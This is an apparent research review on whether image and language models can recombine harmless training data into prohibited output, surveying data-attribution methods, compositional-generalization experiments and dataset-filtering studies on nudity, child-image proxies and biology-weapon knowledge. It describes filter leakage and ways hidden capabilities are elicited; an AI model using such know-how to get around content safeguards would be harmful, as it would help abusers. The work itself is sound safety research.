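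This required so many models that it was practical only because each took 17 seconds to train. A datamodel also works poorly for groups of examples that can replace each other. If a dataset contains 3,000 direct examples, a random half of the dataset will have about 1,500 of them and practically never fewer than 1,300, so the datamodel is fitted without any data on what happens when there are none. Fitting the datamodel to all four rates in the table would not solve the problem, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent an interaction. The best fit would predict 35.75% with everything included (instead of 30%) and 7.75% with neither source (instead of 2%).

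Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose using distributional data attribution to predict how removing an item would change the range of models that training might produce. They define an item's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs when training includes the item and when it doesn't. This difference can be in the average, the spread or the overall shape. To estimate it, they train several models and shift each one's weights using an influence function or a related method.

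Comparing retrained models individually can reveal effects that an average hides. Suppose every model trained with the direct examples produces prohibited output 10% of the time, while half of those trained without them do so 20% of the time and the other half never do. The examples' average effect is zero, but they change each model's rate by 10 percentage points, up or down.

The approach also offers a partial defence of influence functions, which often fail to predict the result of retraining without one item. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this test is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one item from a large dataset changes a model less than the randomness in training does. Their argument is fair for single items, but their demonstrations used small tasks, such as predicting the strength of concrete and recognizing handwritten digits. The estimates also still rely on the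 straight-line approximation that fails for large groups of interchangeable examples.

Another way to save money is to retrain small models and assume a large one would respond to the data the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. This was sometimes true even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Models with 40 million weights, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, were unreliable predictors on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Both consist of factual questions, so models this small may also be unreliable for testing dangerous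 knowledge.

Even a good correlation shows only that changes to the data rank similarly by their effect on small and large models, not that the models' rates are the same. A small model might have a residual rate of zero because it is bad at combining concepts, while a larger model trained on the same filtered data could combine them easily. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared whole sources of data, such as Wikipedia, and removing a rare prohibited category is a much smaller change. Small models are useful for deciding which experiments to run at full size, but they can't establish that a large model lacks a capability.

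Ablation-based counterfactuals avoid retraining by setting up the model so that a data source's influence can be removed later. Dai and Gifford replaced a single diffusion model with a group of models, usually 22, and averaged their predictions at each step of generating a picture. Each member trained on about half of the data, and each data source was used to train a different set of members. To remove a source, they switched off its members and generated the picture again from the same noise. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, so one group can handle that many sources, whereas ordinary retraining would need a new model for each.

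Removing any one source changed the generated pictures less as the training sets grew. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever source Dai and Gifford removed. They call such pictures unattributable and suggest they might fall outside existing copyright rules, since the model did not need access to any particular work to produce them. But they removed only one source at a time, so the test could not detect dependence on the sources as a group.

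Switching off every member that had learned from any of 3,000 scattered direct examples would leave no members. A developer could avoid this by treating the whole prohibited category as one source before training. Dai and Gifford did this with classes of digits and clothing and got results similar to those from retraining. But the method can't be applied to an ordinary model that has already been released.

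Unlearning, unlike retraining, changes an existing model's weights to try to make it behave as though it had never trained on certain items. If the model then stops producing the prohibited content, that doesn't show that the capability depended on those items, because the procedure may also have suppressed the model's ability to combine the components. To find out whether unlearning had the same effect as removing the examples, the developer would have to compare the result with a retrained model, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

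Even perfect unlearning might not suppress the content. Ken Liu and colleagues found that models could still complete many passages that had been removed from their training data, and cautioned that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a harmful text. If a model trained without the direct examples can recombine harmless material into prohibited content, then a perfectly unlearned model, which behaves exactly like it, could do so too.

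## How do models combine things they never saw together?

Nobody can list everything in a commercial model's training data, so it is hard to be sure that an output is a new combination. Researchers therefore train small models on artificial data in which they know every item. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture, on four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The model saw triangles, blue objects and small objects, but never an object with more than one of those properties.

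The model eventually learned to draw all eight combinations of size, color and shape. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw objects with two of the three properties small, blue and triangular, such as small blue circles. The ability to draw small blue triangles, which have all three, appeared suddenly at about the 40th pass.

The suddenness is partly due to arithmetic. A picture counts as a small blue triangle only if the size, colour and shape are all right, so the model's success rate is roughly the product of three separate rates. Suppose it gets shape and size each right 99% of the time but colour only 10% of the time. The combined rate is about 10%. If colour then improves to 95%, the combined rate jumps to 93%, although the average of the three rates rises only from 69% to 98%.

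Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for this. If a model has a probability p of acquiring each of n abilities at every training step, and never loses one, its chance of having all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of learning each ability at each step, it has a 64% chance of having any one ability after 20 steps, but only an 11% chance of having all of a given five. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 79%. This calculation assumes that abilities develop independently, which may not be true of real ones. Still, a developer who tests a filtered model early in training could find no prohibited content and not realize that the model lacks only one of the abilities needed to produce it.

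The researchers then varied how often certain objects appeared. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour, while learning to change shape took more examples and began only above a threshold. The researchers suggest that a filter need not be perfect if it keeps a sensitive concept below such a threshold. This is plausible for a concept that the model can learn only from the filtered pictures. Such a filter would not help with a category that combines two common concepts, since the model might not need any direct examples of it. The developer would also have to know the threshold, which differed between colour and shape even in this tiny dataset.

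### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may be able to make a combination before it does so on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. In some training runs, ordinary requests worked after about 8,000 steps, and in others they never did. But from about 6,000 steps, the researchers could consistently get small blue circles by exaggerating the colour in the request, or by strengthening the component for "blue" in the numbers inside the model. Neither method worked before then, which is good evidence that the methods were bringing out an ability the model already had.

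A model trained on photographs of celebrities, none of them showing a woman in a hat, gave a similar result. After 2 million training steps, it still failed on ordinary requests for a woman in a hat, but changing its internal numbers produced the pictures. A residual rate of zero on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model cannot combine the components.

Both studies also found ways to prevent recombination. In one of Okawa and colleagues' datasets, the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Park and colleagues describe an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Strawberries are nearly always red, and captions rarely mention their color. To reproduce the effect, they deleted "red" from some captions of red triangles. As they deleted it more often, requests for a blue triangle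 produced purple triangles and eventually red ones, because the model had learned that being red was part of being a triangle. Even this did not always remove the ability to draw blue triangles. With half of the captions altered, ordinary requests failed in three runs out of five, but exaggerated requests still produced blue triangles in every run.

### Pictures as mosaics

It is puzzling that diffusion models produce anything new at all. They learn by removing noise from training pictures, and a model that did this perfectly could only return those pictures. At each step, it would compare the noisy picture x with every training picture a and give each one a weight

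W(a) ∝ exp(−‖x − s·a‖² / 2σ²),

where s is how much the added noise has faded the original, σ is the noise level and ‖x − s·a‖ measures the difference across all pixels. It would then move x towards the weighted average. The closest training picture has the largest weight, so x moves closer to it, which increases its weight further, until x is a copy.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that the design of real models lets them combine parts of different training pictures. A convolutional network, a common design for image models, calculates each pixel from a small patch around it. Because the network compares only that patch with the training pictures, one corner of the image can match one training picture and the opposite corner another. The network also treats all positions alike, so it can use a training patch in a different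 place. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the training patch most like its surroundings.

The theory's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and the other all white. With patches of three pixels by three, the theory allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Broad black and white stripes qualify, although neither training picture has a stripe. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

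Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving it the same starting noise as trained networks and comparing the resulting pictures one by one. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.9 or higher on four collections of small pictures. The theory also predicted errors such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is only about five pixels wide, so one leg takes shape without any information about the others. The match was weaker, at 0.77, for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. A theory of pure copying scored only 0.48 on the same network. Large commercial image generators use attention and follow written prompts, which the theory doesn't cover.

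Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extended the idea to models that follow instructions. The models trained on pictures of one to three simple objects and were then asked to draw more. A model given the objects' positions on a grid could draw up to seven. Another, trained on the same pictures but given the positions as a list, could draw no more than three. When Bradley forced the second model to work on patches, each with only the positions inside it, it could draw up to nine. So whether a model recombines can depend on its design as well as its data, and a filter that works for one design might fail for another.

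Bradley also examined a model trained on about 50 million captioned pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A search of the captions found even a cat eating sushi, in a mural. It found no cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model still drew some plausible ones. The search could have missed a picture whose caption left out the cow or the candlestick, but this is fairly convincing evidence that a model trained on real photographs can recombine what it has seen.

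### A fact that no document states

Language models can also infer a fact from scattered clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these places to a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris. One distance would place it on a circle around Sydney, and several distances together would identify it.

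There were five mystery cities, with 5,045 statements about each. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not simply name a neighbour, and added small errors to the distances so that they would not match figures it had already read. Asked to identify each city without writing out any reasoning, the models were right 56% of the time on average. A model that had worked out the five cities but not which was which would have scored 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred, for instance to choose a common food in City 50337 from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries.

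The inference seems to have happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them, the model essentially failed. In another task, they trained models only on the results of coin flips and could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined many training items.

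The distances are indirect evidence, and filtering out every sentence that identified the city would not have stopped the model from learning which city it was. However, GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. It was also trained on thousands of tidy statements about that city alone, while real documents are messier. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because that would require much more complex inferences. This work is partly why Casper and colleagues treat the effect of harmless data on unsafe capabilities as an open question.

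### Two steps without written reasoning

Models have often failed at a task that looks easier, joining just two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several language models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the individual facts, and they generally answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included hundreds of worked examples about other couples.

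Two changes helped models combine facts. They could answer some of the questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document. They could also sometimes join an invented fact to a real one from pretraining. For instance, after learning which programming language a fictional person liked, a model could identify the language's creator. It answered roughly 20% of these questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always joined the facts it recalled.

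A model can therefore know a fact without being able to use it as a link to another fact. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model stores "Hay" in one form as an answer but needs it in another form to start the next question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact but do not use it.

Success on real facts is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the answer beside the name in the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" simply because that often appears near her name. The researchers removed such questions from their test, and one would need to take the same precaution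 before attributing a forbidden capability to recombination.

Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions designed so that guessing or recalling a memorized answer would be unlikely to work. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

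| Model, answering without written reasoning | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model performed at or near chance. There is a small possibility that Gemini used hidden reasoning, because Greenblatt could not turn its reasoning off completely. Stronger models have since come out, so the best current results are probably higher.

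Extra tokens helped even when they contained no useful words. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Small models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, had to join two statements about birth years given in the prompt. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and only some of the largest models reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

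### Too many combinations to have seen

Researchers can also argue for recombination without searching the training data. Yu, Kaur and colleagues did this in 2023 with a test called Skill-Mix. The test picks several skills at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or a particular kind of argument, and asks a language model to write a short text on a given topic that uses all of them. With 100 skills, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, and 100 topics bring the total to about 7.5 billion possible tasks.

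Let C be the number of possible tasks and M the number for which the training data contain an example. A randomly chosen task has a chance of M/C of being one of those. If the model succeeds on a share s of random tasks, then

share of tasks that are both unseen and successful ≥ s − M/C.

Suppose the training data cover 100 million of the 7.5 billion tasks, or 1.3%, and the model succeeds on 10% of all the tasks. Even if it succeeded on every task it had seen, about 8.7 of those 10 percentage points would come from new combinations. The coverage and success rate here are invented. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's results with five skills suggested it was combining them in ways it had not seen in training.

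The argument depends on M being small compared with C. A trillion tokens make ten billion 100-token passages, which is more than the number of tasks, so we have to assume that few of them show five of the listed skills together on a listed topic. The tasks must also be chosen at random, because a person choosing sensible combinations would tend to choose ones that other writers had already used. A passage with four of the five skills doesn't count as an example, although it might help the model a good deal. Language models also did much of the grading, and a lenient grader would make s too high.

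Even if all of this holds, the result is an average over many combinations, so it cannot show how a model learned any particular one. A prohibited category is usually a single combination of perhaps two concepts, and people may have produced many examples of it. 100 skills form only 4,950 pairs, and a large training set could easily contain all of them. Skill-Mix is good evidence that a model can recombine skills, but whether it had to do so in a given case depends on what its training data contained.

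### When recombination is likely

A model is most likely to recombine concepts that are each common in the training data and appear in many different settings. This variety pushes the model to learn the concepts separately, as with colours and most kinds of fruit, but not with redness and strawberries, because strawberries are almost always red. The number of examples matters less if they all show the same pairing. A developer assessing a filter should therefore count the direct examples that got through, check how varied the remaining material on each component is, and test each component in unfamiliar settings.

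How exact the output has to be matters just as much. Thousands of different pictures would count as a yellow strawberry, so a model has many ways to succeed. A model that has read thousands of bread recipes can also write a decent new one, but it can't reproduce the recipe of a particular bakery it has never read about. If that recipe depends on a four-digit number, and nothing else in the data gives a clue to it, a guess will be right one time in 10,000. This may partly explain why filtering seems to work better against specialized scientific knowledge than against unsafe pictures. Removing every explicit statement of a fact isn't always enough, though, because a model can sometimes infer the fact from the remaining data. For example, no training statement identified City 50337 as Paris, but the models often worked it out.

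Written reasoning makes recombination easier because the model can work through a long chain one step at a time. A filtered model that cannot join two facts immediately may do so when it can write out the steps. Errors still accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step chain about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it only about 11% of the time. Checking intermediate results can improve those odds, but if the chain needs a fact that the model never learned and cannot infer, a user or a search tool has to supply it.

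## What happened when unsafe images were removed from image models' training data?

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried to remove every picture of a person from an image generator's training data so that they could release the model's weights without making deepfakes easier. They tuned a classifier to miss fewer than 1% of people and found no misses when they tested it on 1,024 pictures. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the remaining pictures could still have shown people, which could mean hundreds of thousands in a set drawn from several hundred million. Even so, when the researchers tried to make the finished model draw people, they never got a recognizable human. General weakness may explain part of this, because the model was small and drew even an orange triangle less faithfully than an unfiltered model of the same size.

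Connecting the filtered model to CLIP restored some knowledge of people. CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and it was trained on unfiltered data. Together, the two models produced some recognizable facial expressions. CLIP was probably the main source of the faces, because pairing it with an unrelated image generator produced pictures of roughly the same quality.

Most people want an image generator that can draw people, and Stability AI chose a narrower filter for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It used LAION's software to remove adult content from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the choice by saying no critic could explain why it would make sense to publish a model that included both explicit content and images of children.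 This was in effect an argument about recombination.

The filter reduced explicit output but did not end it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) ran 4,703 test prompts and found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity, though a hand check found 60% fewer pictures of male genitals than with version 1.4. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that version 2.1 produced fewer explicit pictures when prompts openly asked for them, but that some prompts about art still produced nude women. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate certain art with nudity. It could have learned this from nude paintings that passed the filter, so the result isn't clear evidence of recombination. The filter also did little about other kinds of content. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022)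 found that 44% of version 2.0's pictures for prompts about hate were inappropriate.

What users shared changed much more than these tests suggest. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models and pictures, for three terms that indicate explicit content. They found 128 results for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for a later model, SDXL. But these figures reflect which models people chose, and anyone who wanted explicit pictures could stay with version 1. Most people who make such pictures also rely on modified models. SDXL had the most explicit results, although Wu and colleagues found the unmodified model safer than its predecessors.

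Even the fall in nudity is hard to attribute to the missing explicit examples. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), version 2 also had a new text encoder, and the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The model may therefore have produced less nudity because it was worse at drawing people in general.

### One model, seven training sets

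Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same 1.2-billion-weight model design on seven datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million images, nearly all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. The researchers removed the flagged images to make the 0% set, and duplicated them to make sets with 5% and 9.6%. They then gave each model the same 10,000 prompts, most of them provocative, and used LlavaGuard to check the images it generated.

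| Flagged share of training images | All unsafe outputs | Nudity | Violence | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.71% | 4.98% | 0.57% | 0.23% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 4.54% | 5.47% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 5.06% | 6.42% | 0.99% | 0.82% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.07% | 7.11% | 1.21% | 0.60% |

The first unsafe images added to the training data had the most effect. Raising the share of unsafe images from zero to 1.2% increased unsafe output by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased it by less than one. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's output was unsafe, so a developer who tested only normal use would have seen no benefit from filtering.

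The share of unsafe images mattered more than the number of times the model saw them. When 1.2% of the images were unsafe, training on 1 million images gave almost the same rate as training on the full set (21.5% against 20.6%). Doubling the training time on data with 0.6% unsafe images raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

Adding examples had a strong effect on the rate of nudity. The first 27,000 or so nude pictures raised it by 1.8 points, and further copies added little. The rates of hate and self-harm hardly changed, but the experiment was a weak test for self-harm. The original data contained only about 200 self-harm pictures, and the researchers added equal numbers of copies from every category to reach 9.6%. The last model's training set therefore contained each self-harm picture about 400 times. Thousands of different pictures might have had a larger effect, because copies add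 no variety.

The researchers also trained each of the 0% and 1.2% models five times and had every version generate five sets of 10,000 pictures. The 0% models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, and the 1.2% models' from 20.6% to 22.9%. The highest rate with filtering was therefore still slightly below the lowest rate without it, but the spread means the 16.6% is less exact than it looks. The published table may also contain an error. For both datasets, its first row is identical to its first column, although the row varies the randomness in generating pictures and the column varies the randomness in training. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The spread for the 0% models is also hard to reconcile with the separate two-seed check, where the final rates nearly agreed.

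### Is the remaining 16.6% recombination?

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the unsafe output that remained after filtering mainly to the model's capacity to "compose unsafe content from individually safe training images". They reached this conclusion after testing several other explanations and finding them insufficient, so it depends on how reliable those tests were.

The filter may have missed direct examples. The stricter filter, which used four classifiers, discarded another 14.7% of the 0% set but lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Only 1.0% of the 0% set was flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, which the researchers consider far too little to explain the output. Comparing that share directly with the output rate is misleading, because a flagged share of 1.2% added 4 points in their own experiment. Still, 4 points would leave most of the 16.6% unexplained.

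Unsafe images that all four classifiers missed are a bigger worry. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared image moderation tools with human judgements and found high precision but low recall, meaning that most images the tools flag are harmful but they miss many others that are. If the same is true of these four classifiers, even the most strictly filtered training set may have contained many direct examples.

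Classifier errors also affect the measured rate of unsafe output. For the same pictures from the 0% model, two classifiers put the unsafe share at 9.2%, LlavaGuard at 16.6% and the fourth at 19.3%. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of that model's pictures, about twice the share at the end. The classifier was probably reacting to malformed pictures, since the model is unlikely to have been better at producing unsafe content before it could draw properly. The researchers saw something similar when they fine-tuned another model for too long and its damaged pictures set off the classifier. Low recall would instead make the true rate higher than the measured one. Filtering reduced unsafe output according to all four classifiers, so the differences between models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

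The text encoder is another possible source. The 0% model's rate was 14.7% when CLIP's encoder replaced the usual one, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe concepts. The researchers describe the SafeCLIP result as a 42% reduction from their usual encoder. However, CLIP is the fairer comparison because it has the same design as SafeCLIP, and the reduction from CLIP is about a third.

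SafeCLIP may lower the rate because it lacks knowledge that the other encoders supply, or because it fails to pass on the user's request. An image model that can draw a naked person won't do so if the encoder has turned the prompt into something else. In that case, the lower rate wouldn't show where the capability came from.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the encoder's role by looking for an "unsafe direction" in its output. They averaged the difference between its outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, then removed that direction while the model generated pictures. The unsafe rate was 16.8%, compared with 15.6% with nothing removed and 15.4% with a random direction removed. So the encoder does not carry the unsafe content along that one direction. It could still carry it in a more complicated form, which SafeCLIP's training might have disrupted.

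Unsafe knowledge passed on through the generated training pictures is probably not the main explanation, because the rate was higher (23.1%) with filtered web photographs. The smaller number of photographs, 1.5 million, does not explain the increase, since a filtered set of only 769,000 generated pictures gave 15.3%. Photographs may have taught the model more about real bodies and injuries, or the classifier may be more likely to flag realistic pictures. The researchers did not test whether the ready-made image networks that guided the training contributed.

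Another result supports recombination more directly. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the 0% model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model had apparently seen no new unsafe examples, so it probably already had most of what it needed and became better at using it. Similarly, the small models had the ability to draw a blue circle well before they did so on request. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, which raises measured unsafe rates whatever the new data contain. But some of the underlying knowledge could have come from unsafe images that the original filter missed.

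Recombination is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the remaining output, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it recombination explains. The explanation is most convincing for categories such as weapons and violence, where harmless pictures contain nearly all of the parts. Nudity and sexual content made up only 5.1 of the 16.6 points. To test recombination directly, the researchers would have had to remove a component concept as well.

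### Removing pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues removed one component, pictures of children. A model that has never seen a child should be unable to combine children with sexual content, however much lawful pornography it has seen. Finding every picture of a child is difficult, since the researchers counted drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body. They tested more than 20 automatic methods on two hand-labelled sets of captioned web images: a sample of 10,000 from CC3M, a general collection, and a sample of 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with human faces.

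| Best method using | Children found, CC3M | Other images wrongly flagged, CC3M | Children found, LAION-Face | Other images wrongly flagged, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Images only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions of them in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged more than a third of the pictures without children. For LAION-Face, the researchers estimated that the most accurate method would take 11,920 days to check every picture one at a time and cost about $23,400. They used a cheaper method that found 87.3% of the children.

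The filters removed about 27% of each dataset. The researchers estimated that the filters left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, roughly 0.6% and 2.1% of the remaining pictures. They then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. Because they could not test illegal content, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy. People recruited online rated whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

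The filtered models still produced the proxy easily. With prompts written by the researchers, a user would need 12 queries for a 95% chance of at least one success with the filtered CC3M model, and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model. By the formula for repeated attempts, those counts imply success rates of about 23% and 30% per query, respectively. With automatically improved prompts, the counts fell to 9 and 7.

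Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that filtering added up to about 10 queries. The unfiltered model must then have needed only two or three, so it succeeded more than 60% of the time. Filtering therefore cut the success rate per query by more than half, but a determined user would hardly have noticed. It offered even less protection against users who could modify the model. After further training on benign images, the filtered models needed at most one more query than the unfiltered ones.

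The filter also made the children in the generated images look older. On average, raters judged them to be about seven and a half years old in images from the unfiltered models and about 15 in images from the filtered ones. The detector may have missed more teenagers than young children, because teenagers look more like adults, or the filtered models may have been generating young-looking adults. Either way, the filtered models had lost some of their ability to generate young children. The shift also makes the number of queries less certain, because an image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child, which is hard to judge when the person looks about 15.

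These results do not prove recombination, because the filtered models were still trained on thousands of pictures of children, some of whom presumably wore glasses. If one in 20 did (an invented figure), the filtered CC3M data would have contained about 490 direct examples of the proxy, and the filtered LAION-Face data about 26,000. The models may have learned from those examples, or they may have learned about children and glasses separately, from other pictures of children and from pictures of adults in glasses, and combined the two. The larger number of leaked pictures in LAION-Face may help explain why that model needed fewer queries, although it was also better at generating children in general.

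The study's main conclusion, about whether filtering protects against misuse, doesn't depend on whether the model recombined concepts or learned from pictures that got through the filter. But the difference matters a great deal if a developer cites the study as evidence that its own model could have acquired a forbidden capability without direct examples.

### A character that did not exist yet

No one can be certain that a filter has removed every image of a child from a large dataset. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character. Sprigatito could not have been in the training data because it was released in November 2022, after the model had finished training. The researchers tried the character's name and 20 written descriptions of it, five times each, and the model never drew it. By the rule of three, about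 100 failures in a row mean that the success rate for such prompts was probably below 3%.

After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers worried that the name had helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat, but a scrambled version of the name still led to 85 successes.

In this experiment, the model could not assemble the character from cats, leaves and colours, even with a description, so it needed direct examples to learn that design. Once it had them, it could add glasses to the character. Unless many of the new pictures already showed the character in glasses, this was recombination. It is better evidence of recombination than the experiment with children, because no leaked examples could have helped.

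The failure to draw Sprigatito is weak evidence that a perfect filter would stop a model from drawing children. Sprigatito is a Pokémon character with an arbitrary design, whereas children share most of their features with adults. A model that had never seen a child might still get fairly close by drawing a small, young-looking person.

### Comparing the two studies

Friedrich and colleagues removed pictures that were themselves unsafe and left most of the component material in place. Creţu and colleagues instead removed most pictures of one component, which also removed most of the direct examples of their proxy.

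| | Friedrich and colleagues | Creţu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from training | Unsafe images in nine categories | Images of children |
| Tested for | The same nine categories | A child wearing glasses |
| Judged by | Classifiers | People |
| Known or suspected leakage | 1.0% of images, flagged by most of the other classifiers | About 0.6% and 2.1% of images |
| Success rate without filtering | 20.6% | Probably above 60% |
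| Success rate with filtering | 16.6% | About 23% and 30% |

In the first study, filtering reduced unsafe output by only about a fifth. In the second, it reduced the success rate by more than half, even though thousands of pictures of children remained. The model without people fits the same pattern, since its developers removed a component more thoroughly and could not get it to produce a recognizable person. One would expect these results if image models rely heavily on recombination, because such models could produce a combination missing from their training data as long as its parts remained.

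The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different prompts, content and ways of judging the pictures, and because removing a component always removes direct examples with it. Memorized exposure could produce a similar pattern if the classifiers in the first study missed a larger share of the direct examples than the detectors in the second did. Nobody knows whether this happened, because only Creţu and colleagues measured their filter's recall against human labels.

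Someone could separate the two explanations by removing only the pictures of children wearing glasses from the training data, while keeping those of other children and of adults with glasses. If the model still drew children wearing glasses about as often as before, and a manual check found almost no such pictures left in the data, that would be strong evidence of recombination. The experiment would be lawful and would require training one more model like those Creţu and colleagues had already trained, plus finding the pictures to remove.

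## What happened when text on dangerous subjects was removed from language models' training data?

Researchers can lawfully train one model with text on dangerous subjects and another without it, a comparison they can't lawfully make with images of child abuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each, and varied how they filtered the text.

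To filter the data, the researchers had another language model read about 15,000 papers on sensitive topics and list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A strong filter discarded all the flagged documents. A weaker one passed them to a classifier, which could return harmless ones to the dataset. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

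The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they used two subsets designed to make such shortcuts less useful. For a multiple-choice test, they dropped questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. For a cloze test, they measured the probability the model gave each option as an answer, without showing it the options together. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

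| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filter with classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Filtering removed all of the unfiltered model's gain over guessing on the cloze test, but less than half of its gain on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn tricks for picking among options, and these tricks probably still work on some questions. But the cloze test is also harder, so it could miss partial knowledge that is enough to rule out a wrong option.

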